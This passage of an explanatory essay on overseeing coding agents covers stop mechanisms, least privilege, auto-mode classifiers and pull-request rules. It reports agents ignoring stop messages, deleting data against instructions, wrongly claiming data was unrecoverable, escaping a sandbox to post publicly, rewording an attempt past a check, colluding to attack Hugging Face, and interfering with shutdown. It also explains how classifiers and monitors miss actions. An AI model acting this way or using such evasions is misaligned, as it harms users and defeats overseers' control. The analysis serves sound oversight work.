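If Alice is that person, she has to answer for the new column and can't blame the agent. Bob and everyone else know whom to ask about it. But the principle doesn't determine whose message the model follows. If Bob asks for the column while Alice is in a meeting and the agent adds it, she becomes responsible for a decision she hasn't seen.

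A product could give the responsible person's instructions priority over everyone else's. Linear's guidelines don't call for this, and the harness would have to identify each sender and enforce the ranking. Bob also couldn't correct an obvious mistake while Alice was away. A milder rule would let anyone narrow the task but only Alice widen it. Bob could then tell the agent to leave another file alone, but his new column would need her approval. Someone would still have to decide which requests widen the task, and if the model decides, the rule is no more binding than any other instruction it receives.

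Good records at least let people find out later who asked for what. GitHub's co-author credit also covers changes requested on the pull request, so if Bob asks for the column there, his name should appear on the commit that adds it. Claude Tag's pull requests list Claude's GitHub app as the author and link back to the Slack thread, so a reader has to work out from the conversation who asked for the column. When Claude posts from a thread to a different channel, it names the person who last addressed it in the thread, who could be Bob even if Alice started the work.

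### Least privilege in automated workflows

When a workflow runs unattended, nobody is there to notice a suspicious request. GitHub advises reviewers to block any workflow that puts untrusted text into a prompt without sanitising it, or that runs a model's output as commands without validating it. For anything that touches production, it wants human approval between the step that analyses the text and the step that acts on it.

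GitHub also recommends least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Its Agentic Workflows, which run agents as automated jobs in a repository, apply this by default. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, only people with write access or higher can trigger them, and any permission the workflow's author doesn't specify defaults to none.

In *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub assumes that filtering will sometimes fail. It also expects an agent to try to read and change things it shouldn't, and to misuse the channels it legitimately has. GitHub therefore keeps secrets away from the agent, holds its proposed writes until they are vetted, and logs everything. Claude Tag similarly keeps passwords and keys outside the machine where the agent works, and a proxy attaches them only to requests that an administrator's rules allow.

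These limits apply no matter whose words the model follows. Even if the stranger's request got past every filter, an agent with read-only access couldn't change the configuration. Least privilege is less useful in the disagreement between Alice and Bob, because the agent needs permission to edit files whether or not it adds the column. Without credentials for the live database, it can't add the column there, but its pull request can still include a file that adds the column at the next release.

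## Stopping an agent

Suppose Alice decides at minute 15 that the agent shouldn't be working on the payments page at all. There are four ways to stop it.

1. Alice can write "please stop" and rely on the model to comply.
2. She can send a command that the harness recognises, which ends the loop without any further output from the model.
3. She or the platform can end the agent's process, or shut down the machine it runs on.
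4. An administrator can withdraw the passwords and keys that the agent uses.

| Kind of stop | What halts | How fast | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words to the model | Whatever the model stops doing in response | After the current tool call, or never | Everything, if the model doesn't comply |
| Command to the harness | New requests to the model and new tool calls | Usually at once, if the harness recognises the command | Background processes, and in some products the current tool call |
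| Ending the process or machine | The agent and the programs that end with it | Seconds to minutes | Jobs on other machines and other agents' sessions |
| Withdrawing credentials | Access to the services that accept them | When each service next checks them | Work on the agent's own machine, and requests a service has already accepted |

### Asking the model to stop

Unless the harness has special handling for "please stop", it treats it as an ordinary steering message and delivers it after the current tool call finishes. The loop then ends only if the model's next reply contains no tool call. The model might instead run the tests one last time, or start reverting edits that Alice wanted to keep. Any test server the agent started in the background keeps running until something shuts it down.

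A model that complies when asked to stop can leave the code in a consistent state. If the agent is halfway through renaming a function in 30 files, the model can finish or undo the renaming and report what it did, whereas a sudden halt leaves some files with the old name and some with the new. Asking is therefore reasonable when the work is unwanted but harmless. It's a poor choice when Alice wants to stop the agent because it has been ignoring her, since it may ignore this request too.

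### Commands that the harness intercepts

A harness can check each message for a stop command before the model receives it. In the open-source agent OpenClaw, the command "/stop" ends the current run, clears the messages waiting for that session and stops any sub-agents that the agent started. Stopping background processes requires a separate command. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* advises users to ask the agent to run that command, so stopping them still depends on the model.

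A stop button is less reliable when it belongs to a different company from the agent. In Linear, a user can choose "Send stop request" from a menu, and Linear sends the agent's server a message marked with a stop signal. Linear's *Signals* states that once the agent receives this message, it "must not perform any further actions", such as code changes or API calls (requests to other software). The agent should then send a final message confirming that it has stopped and describing its current state.

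Linear describes no mechanism for enforcing this. The agent's developer has to write the code that ends the loop when the signal arrives. A careless developer could instead add "the user wants you to stop" to the model's history. The signal would then be a request again, which the model might not follow, and Alice could not tell from the menu entry, which looks the same either way.

Slack similarly divides the work of stopping an agent between its platform and the developer's app. According to Slack's *Agent sessions*, users see a stop button only if the agent's developer has subscribed to the event that a click produces. Otherwise they see a loading indicator that they can't click. When someone presses the button, Slack cuts off any message the agent is streaming into the thread and sends the event to the developer's app. The app "should" then stop its work for that thread, clean up and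 tell the user that it has stopped.

If the app ignores the event, the agent's text stops mid-sentence but the agent keeps editing code. The status in Slack doesn't reliably show whether the agent has stopped, because only the app can report that work has ended. Without that report, the status stays at "processing" for up to an hour. Slack then changes it to "active", meaning ready for the next prompt, and removes the stop button, even if the agent is still working.

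In a Slack thread, Devin's harness treats "stop" only as a command to mute. Cognition doesn't say that the command also halts work already under way, so Devin may continue making the mistake that prompted the message. Devin's dedicated code channels have a separate control that can stop the agent "at any moment".

Cognition's *Slack*, the user guide to this integration, lists further keywords, but not "stop". "EXIT" ends the session, while "sleep" suspends it until anyone posts another message in the thread. Cognition keeps a snapshot of the sleeping machine so that Devin can resume with its files and history. If Alice types "sleep" and Bob replies "good call", his reply could restart the work.

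### Ending the process or the machine

GitHub's agent runs on GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated jobs for a repository. According to GitHub, the Stop session button ends that Actions run and leaves only the commits already pushed. Alice's agent pushes nothing before minute 20, so stopping it at minute 15 would probably discard all its edits along with its temporary machine.

GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference* describes how Actions cancels a run. It doesn't mention Copilot, but the agent's run probably ends the same way. The server sends a cancellation message to the machine, which sends the running program an interrupt signal, the equivalent of pressing Ctrl-C. If the program hasn't exited after 7.5 seconds, the machine sends a termination signal and waits another 2.5 seconds. Then it kills the program and any processes the program started.

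On this schedule, Alice's test run would end within about ten seconds of the cancellation message reaching the machine. Those ten seconds give a well-written program time to save its files and release anything it has locked. If the machine fails to carry out the cancellation, the server forcibly ends the remaining work after five minutes.

Cancelling doesn't stop every GitHub Actions job. Developers can attach a condition that makes a job run regardless of what happened before, and GitHub leaves such jobs running when someone cancels. The condition is meant for clean-up work, but if a company ran its own agent in such a job, the cancel button might not stop the agent.

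Some work can continue after the agent's process ends. On an ordinary computer, a program can detach itself from the one that started it and keep running without it. Shutting down the machine ends these detached programs too, but not work that other machines have taken on. If the agent has asked a server to deploy a new version of the shop, the server may finish the deployment after the agent has stopped. A database may likewise finish a long query after the program that sent it has stopped.

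The stop also applies to only one session. Alice's other agents continue, and if an automation started this session, the next scheduled run or matching event can start a new one. To prevent that, someone has to turn off the automation as well.

GitLab's feature request *Ability to cancel a flow session* describes a time when users could stop a remote agent session only by shutting down the whole pipeline, the set of automated jobs it ran in. Users had trouble finding this option, and afterwards it was hard to tell a pipeline someone had stopped from one that had failed. This matters for oversight because a colleague who thinks the pipeline crashed may restart it.

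Software can restart the work too. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) introduced a feature that resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart. This is useful after a power cut, but a user who killed the program to end a task should check that the task doesn't resume when the program restarts.

### Withdrawing credentials

An administrator can leave the agent running but revoke its access. If the administrator cancels the key that the agent uses for its repository, the agent can still edit files on its own machine, but the code-hosting platform will reject its next push. This works even if nobody can find the machine or the harness doesn't respond to any stop command, because the block is enforced on the platform.

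How quickly cancelling an agent's keys stops it depends on how each service checks them. A service that looks up the key on every request refuses the agent's next request. Some services issue a signed pass and accept it until it expires, without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. If the pass lasts an hour, the agent may keep its access for up to an hour. A request that the service has already accepted usually goes through.

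An agent may hold keys to several services, and it can still use any service whose key isn't revoked. In Claude Tag, a proxy attaches the keys, so an administrator could cut access in one place. But cancelling a shared service account to stop a single session would probably also interrupt colleagues' sessions that rely on it. The agent may also try other routes when its requests are refused, so withdrawing its keys works best alongside a stop that ends the agent's loop.

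### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue tried and failed to stop an OpenClaw agent by typing to it. Yue directs "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The agent was sorting email, not writing code, but OpenClaw runs in the same kind of loop as a coding agent and did the task by running commands.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced her posts and described her screenshot. She had told the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. It started deleting anyway. One of its commands carried the comment "Nuclear option" and moved everything older than 15 February to the trash unless it was on a list of messages to keep. Yue was on her phone, and she sent four messages in about three minutes:

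- 6:00 pm: "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing"
- 6:01 pm: "Do not do that"
- 6:02 pm: "Stop don't do anything"
- 6:03 pm: "STOP OPENCLAW"

The agent kept running commands. Yue wrote that she "had to RUN" to her Mac mini, where OpenClaw was installed. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she had "killed all the processes on the host". By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

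Yue's explanation is that compaction lost her instruction. The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to check this one. Her explanation is plausible, because a summary that kept the general task but lost the exception would have left the model with a reason to keep deleting.

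When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence against her explanation. Her question had repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given this answer even if the summary had left the instruction out.

Compaction can explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after the user wrote "Stop don't do anything". Even if a summary had dropped the earlier instruction, "don't action until I tell you to", the stop message came later, so the model could still have obeyed it. OpenClaw's code and documentation suggest two possible reasons the stop messages failed.

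The first is that the harness didn't recognise them. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, shows that the earlier version accepted only six words apart from "/stop": stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the whole message, so the harness would have treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as conversation. PC Gamer also noticed that Yue never sent "stop" on its own, and quoted another user who told her that doing so would have ended the run.

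The second possibility is that the messages didn't reach the model in time. *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's January documentation in OpenSkyNet, a modified version of the program, describes a default setting that holds new messages until the current run ends and then delivers them together. Under that setting, the model would have received all of Yue's messages only after it had finished deleting. A recognised stop command doesn't wait in this queue.

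Yue's version and settings are unknown, so neither possibility is certain. The model may also have received the messages and carried on, or spent those minutes running a single long command. One command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", which suggests a single tool call could delete many batches of email. All accounts of the incident rely on Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that it wasn't real.

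OpenClaw (2026) released a version with a longer list of stop phrases on 25 February, two days after Yue's post. The list in its current documentation includes all three of her commands, and new messages now reach the model during a run by default. But the harness still requires an exact match, so it treats "stop deleting my emails" as an ordinary message.

Strict matching keeps a harness from mistaking a correction for a stop command. If Alice writes "stop using the saved balance", she wants the agent to continue with a different approach, but a harness that reacted to the first word would end her session. A Stop button avoids this ambiguity because people don't click it to change an agent's approach.

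Yue's successful stop also required her to reach the computer. She might have been able to revoke the agent's access to her email from her phone, since email providers generally allow this in account settings. It's hard to think of that in three minutes, so people who run agents have reason to decide beforehand which stop they will use and to test that it works from wherever they are likely to be.

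### Would an agent try to prevent a stop?

The OpenClaw incident can be explained without assuming that the agent was trying to stay on, but researchers were working on that possibility well before language-model agents were common. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning programs, explains how the problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score. If a program scores zero after shutdown, it gains by preventing shutdown when it expects to score more than zero by continuing, and by causing shutdown when it expects to score less.

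In their 2016 paper on safely interruptible agents, Orseau and Armstrong wanted a program that a person could interrupt repeatedly during training without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition. An interruption temporarily replaces the program's chosen action with another. The program is safely interruptible if it still eventually learns the behaviour that would score best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

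Their main result is that some learning methods have this property and others don't. Two common methods estimate the value *Q* of an action from the reward *r* it brings and the situation *s*′ it leads to:

Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*)

Sarsa: *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, while Sarsa uses *a*′, the action the program takes there.

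Suppose one route leads to a reward of 10 and a second leads to a reward of 6. On the first route, a person overrides the program's next action half the time, and the program then gets nothing. Ignoring the discount, Sarsa values the first route at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the program learns to avoid the person by taking the second route. Q-learning still values the first route at 10, because the override doesn't change what the best action would have earned.

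The result for Q-learning assumes that the program explores enough. The chance of interruption must also start low enough for the program to learn, then rise towards certainty so that it reliably responds. The theorem assumes that the interruption works and covers only what the program learns from it, so it couldn't have helped with a stop message that the harness failed to recognise.

It carries over to language-model agents only in part. Using an agent doesn't normally change the underlying model, so the model doesn't learn from being stopped unless the developer later trains on the session. The training method then matters. Developers often use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model directly towards behaviour that scored well. AI Safety Gridworlds lists policy gradient and Sarsa among the methods that aren't safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change is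 sometimes enough. A developer could also leave interrupted sessions out of training or avoid scoring them as failures.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They asked when a robot would want a person to be able to switch it off. The robot tries to do what the person values but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If *u* is the action's value to the person and switching off is worth zero, the three choices are worth

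act: E[*u*], switch off: 0, let the person decide: E[max(*u*, 0)]

where E is the average over what the robot thinks *u* might be. A rational person who knows *u* allows the action when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative. Letting the person decide is therefore never worse than the other two choices, and it's better whenever the robot thinks *u* could be either.

Suppose a robot is deciding whether to use the saved balance on Alice's page. It estimates a 70% chance that the change would benefit her by 10 and a 30% chance that it would harm her by 15. Acting at once is worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 on average. Letting Alice decide is worth 7 on average, because she would block the change if it were harmful. If the robot were certain that the change was good, it would gain nothing by asking her.

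The argument weakens if the person makes mistakes. If Alice chooses wrongly with probability *e*, letting her decide is worth 7 − 11.5*e*. Once she is wrong more than about 39% of the time, the robot does better to ignore her, even though it only wants what is good for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise points out that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, with an imperfectly rational person, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, but Alice's example shows that uncertainty isn't sufficient.

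The game assumes a robot that tries to satisfy the person's preferences and keeps a sensible estimate of them. Nobody has shown that language-model agents work this way. A model may produce "I'll wait for your approval" because of its training or its prompt, without calculating anything like E[*u*]. The OpenClaw agent's later apology isn't evidence of such a calculation. The game also assumes that the person knows whether the action is good, but Alice may not have noticed the saved balance.

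The theory is most relevant to an agent that can reach its own controls. The game's robot can disable its switch, but Alice's agent works on a temporary machine that GitHub can shut down from outside. An agent on a user's computer may have enough access to edit the harness's settings or start a process that keeps running after the harness stops. In some experiments, language models with access to their own shutdown mechanism have interfered with it to finish a task, though results varied with the model and the instructions. The practical solution is to keep the stop control out of the agent's reach, so that it works however the model behaves.

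### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to intervene, or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

Most coding agents probably don't fall under Article 14. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, for example as a safety component in machinery, or if its intended use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Writing software isn't on the list, and neither autonomy nor access to a company's code makes a system high-risk by itself. If Alice's agent wrote code for a tool that ranks job applicants, Article 14 would apply to the tool, but normally not to the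 agent. Article 14 could cover an agent whose provider intended it for a listed use, such as running safety functions in an electricity network.

Reaching a "safe state" requires more than halting the agent. If an agent is converting the shop's customer records to a new format, killing its process within ten seconds may leave half of them converted and the payments page unable to read the rest. A database can prevent this by treating the conversion as a single transaction, which it undoes if the program stops before finishing. Someone has to set this up before the conversion starts, because the stop button alone can't provide that protection.

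## Actions that take effect before any pull request is reviewed

If Alice's agent converts the shop's live customer records at minute 13, the pull request it opens at minute 40 may not show the conversion, because the records aren't files in the repository. Even if Bob refuses the merge, the records will stay converted.

Pull-request review covers only the changes in the pull request, but during a session an agent's commands can change anything that its network connection and credentials let it reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives examples from the company's internal incident log. Claude deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database, which serves live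 customers. Anthropic describes the model as overeager in all three cases because it went further with the task than the user intended.

| What the agent changes | Does rejecting the pull request undo it? | What else can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Code on its branch, or a migration file that runs at the next release | Yes, unless somebody reuses the branch | Nothing else is needed |
| Files or a test database on the session's temporary machine | No, but they disappear with the machine | Nothing else is needed |
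| Records in a live database | No | A backup, which lacks any changes customers made after it |
| Cloud servers and storage | No | Deleting or rebuilding them, though the bill remains and deleted data may be gone |
| A published software package | No | Withdrawing it, though people who installed it still have it |
| Emails and chat messages | No | A correction, which arrives after people have read the original |
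| Public posts | No | Deleting the post, but not the copies |

Opening a pull request on a public repository publishes the code. CI may also run that code before anyone has read it, unless a person must approve CI runs first.

### The Replit database deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. On 18 July 2025, he posted that the agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. He had told it not to proceed without his permission, and SaaStr says he warned it eleven times in capital letters. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

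Nothing stopped the agent from deleting the database. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's documentation already said that a rollback reverses database changes, as the technology news site The Stack pointed out. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. On 20 July, the agent broke another freeze seconds after Lemkin posted that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such products.

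The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model. The more basic problem was that Lemkin's app used the same database for development and live data, which he hadn't realised, so a mistake made while building the app immediately affected the live records. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent.

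### An unauthorised post to GitHub, disclosed July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions ask for a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox and then opened a public pull request.

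OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The harm came from opening the pull request, which made the method public, and closing it couldn't make the method private again.

Earlier models had met the same restrictions and given up on posting. The sandbox had seemed stronger than it was because no model had tested it for long enough.

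After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Because checking single actions hadn't been enough, it added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause the session and alert the user. In another incident, an automatic check blocked the model's first attempt to recover other systems' private solutions, and the model rearranged its next attempt so that the check wouldn't recognise it.

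OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions. It gives no rates, and it rated every action the safeguards missed as low severity. That rating seems too lenient to me, because one missed action was a command to kill every process the model could on its machine, which failed to run only because it timed out.

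### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted a set of cybersecurity evaluations, running tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Each agent's instructions were to break into a test program using only one specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated what happened next. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that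 hosts AI models and datasets, partly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

The attack ended without anyone at OpenAI noticing it and deliberately stopping it. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, because the agents hadn't discussed running out of budget at that time. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest, then revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, when agents were also gaining administrator access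 to one of its research clusters. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that a team had seen signs of unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. Monitors that read the models' reasoning were running on most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

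For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That default matters because agents can do a lot of damage while people are still investigating.

These agents were taking a security test with some of the usual safeguards off, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would attack another company. But their actions affected other people's machines within minutes, and a reviewer reading their final submissions would have been days too late to stop them.

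### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

If the sandbox around Alice's agent has no network route to the live database, no command run inside it can alter the records. But useful work often needs some access. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

The sandbox in OpenAI's security tests let agents install software from an internal package service, and flaws in that service meant they could escape. A sandbox's security therefore depends on the security of every service it lets the agent use.

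Replit's current design is a simple example of least privilege. According to Replit, its agent can edit the development database but can't modify the production one, and it reads live data through a read-only copy. If the agent deletes a table in the development database, customers keep their data.

The agent can still affect production indirectly. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but the user has to understand the question. If she doesn't confirm that a column has only been renamed, Replit drops its data. This approval step presumably doesn't cover an outside database whose password the user has stored in the project.

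Many developers instead write limits into a standing instruction file, much as Lemkin wrote his in chat. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules in such files with the controls built into Claude Code. Based on an automatic classifier, the built-in controls cover an estimated 16.6% of the rules, and a check against human labels suggests the true share is lower. A permission rule can block a named command or folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what a file contains. For most of these rules, the developer must rely on the model's cooperation or find another control.

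### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Refusing a permission prompt stops an action before it has any effect. But the user may see dozens of prompts an hour, nearly all for harmless commands, and people who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

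Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An individual approval gives almost no evidence of whether the user examined the command. Suppose Alice answers 1,000 prompts, examines 500 of the commands, and refuses 30 of those she examined and none of the others. Then 470 of her 970 approvals followed an examination. Learning that she approved a given command lowers the probability that she examined it only from 50% to 48.5%.

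More generally, if she examines a share *x* of the prompts and approves a share *A*,

P(examined | approved) = (*x* − (1 − *A*)) / *A*

At an approval rate *A* of 97%, Alice's approval of a command never raises the chance that she examined it, and lowers that chance by at most three percentage points. The share of commands she examines, *x*, could still be anywhere from 3% to 100%. So if the agent damages the live database and the log shows that Alice approved the command, Bob still can't tell whether she read it.

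Measuring users' attention requires planting a command they ought to refuse, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers. According to a summary on the website Hyrax, 143 of them, or 13.6%, blocked the dangerous command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as approval fatigue would predict. The result doesn't separate testers who didn't read the command from those who read it and didn't see the danger. The testers may also have faced lower stakes than a developer approving commands on an employer's systems.

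Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through prompts. That is probably part of the explanation, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a command to list some files, so the gap doesn't directly measure attention.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic responded by having a model answer most of the prompts. The company released this feature, called auto mode, as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and to all users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Many users had chosen a setting that turns off every prompt to avoid interruptions, and auto mode is meant to replace that setting.

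The harness sorts each action before any classifier sees it. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because people can review those later through version control. It sends everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, to a classifier. When a user turns on auto mode, the harness also suspends any broad permissions they granted earlier, such as a rule allowing any shell command, because these would let the most dangerous actions skip the classifier.

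In Alice's session, the edit that switches to the saved balance would go ahead unchecked, and Bob would have to catch it in the diff. A command that altered the live database would go to the classifier.

The classifier is a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version. It checks an action against more than twenty default block rules, including rules against mass deletion, sending data to unknown services, disabling logs and deploying to production. It then checks a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them from the shared server, because the user may have meant only her local copies.

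To make this judgement, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the output of tools, because injected instructions would usually appear there. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent cancels a job whose number Alice never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

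A second system scans tool output for injected instructions before the agent receives it, and adds a warning if it finds any. Another check runs when one agent delegates work to another. The receiving agent gets its instructions as a user message, so without the check, a task the user never requested would look authorised. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that one agent hesitated over unauthorised code, then proceeded because another agent had written "GO".

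When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the process instead.

### Misses, false alarms and later figures

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons through only the actions that the first flagged. Anthropic tested both on real tool calls by its staff, on dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and on artificial attempts to send data out.

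| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, from 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, from 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. The 17% is the most relevant figure for someone like Alice, but also the least certain. It comes from about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

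In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", and the classifier counted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this and whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

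Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be justified. If the harness asked Alice about every block, she could soon tire of these questions too. Returning the block to the agent avoids that. At a rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions.

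In March, Anthropic described auto mode as an improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who checked every action carefully. By August, it claimed that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it had tested. Both claims can be true because the testers in the August study weren't careful reviewers. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and according to Hyrax its rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. The planted commands may have been easier to recognise than the overeager actions in the March test, of which it caught 83%, so the higher rate doesn't show that the classifier improved. Anthropic ran both tests on its own product.

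Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default in the terminal and in VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, so new users who keep the default no longer begin by approving commands one at a time. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that unattended runs still start in manual mode. When auto mode launched in March, Anthropic still recommended running Claude Code in a sandboxed environment, The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reported. That remains sensible because roughly one dangerous action in six or more may get through.

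Fewer interruptions can also mean more code to review. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Heavy users may be more likely to adopt the mode, but if the mode causes even part of the increase, reviewers will have more diffs to read, and nobody will have checked those edits as the agent made them.

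## What a pull-request gate enforces

At minute 40, the saved balance is one changed line in the diff of a new pull request. On GitHub, an administrator can create a branch protection rule that requires someone to approve the pull request. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a new rule blocks only deleting the branch and force-pushing to it by default. Every other condition, including review, is optional. Private repositories on GitHub's free plan can't have protected branches.

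### The rules one by one

| Setting | What GitHub verifies | What GitHub can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | Enough accounts with write access clicked "Approve" | That anyone read or understood the diff |
| Code owners | An account listed as an owner of the changed files approved | That the owner looked at those files |
| Required checks | Each named check ended as successful, skipped or neutral | That the tests would catch the mistake |
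| Dismissal of old approvals | The diff hasn't changed since the approval | That a reviewer who approves again read the new part |
| Administrators' bypass | The account that merges has administrator rights | That there was a good reason to skip the review |

An administrator can require a pull request without requiring any approvals, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* (rulesets are a newer version of branch protection rules). A developer would then have to open a pull request but could merge it straight away. If the rule requires one approval, it has to come from an account with write access other than the author's.

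Bob can also click "Request changes". GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* calls this button "purely informational" unless a rule requires pull requests. With such a rule, his objection blocks the merge until he approves. If he's unavailable, anyone with write access, including Alice, can dismiss the objection unless an administrator has restricted who may do so. Alice would still need someone else's approval to merge.

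The approving account doesn't have to belong to a person. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting to stop its automated jobs from approving pull requests, because a user could have a job approve a change that no other user had reviewed (GitHub, 2022). It left these approvals on by default so that existing workflows wouldn't break. Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let Copilot's reviewer give approvals that count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

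Code owners are people or teams listed in a file as responsible for particular parts of the code. If Bob owns the payments folder, a change there needs his approval, or that of any one owner if there are several. Rulesets can require approvals from up to 15 teams, each for its own set of files. This is a good way to have somebody who knows the ledger review the saved balance. However, the rule matches file paths, so it wouldn't require Bob's approval if the agent made the same change in a shared helper file outside his folder.

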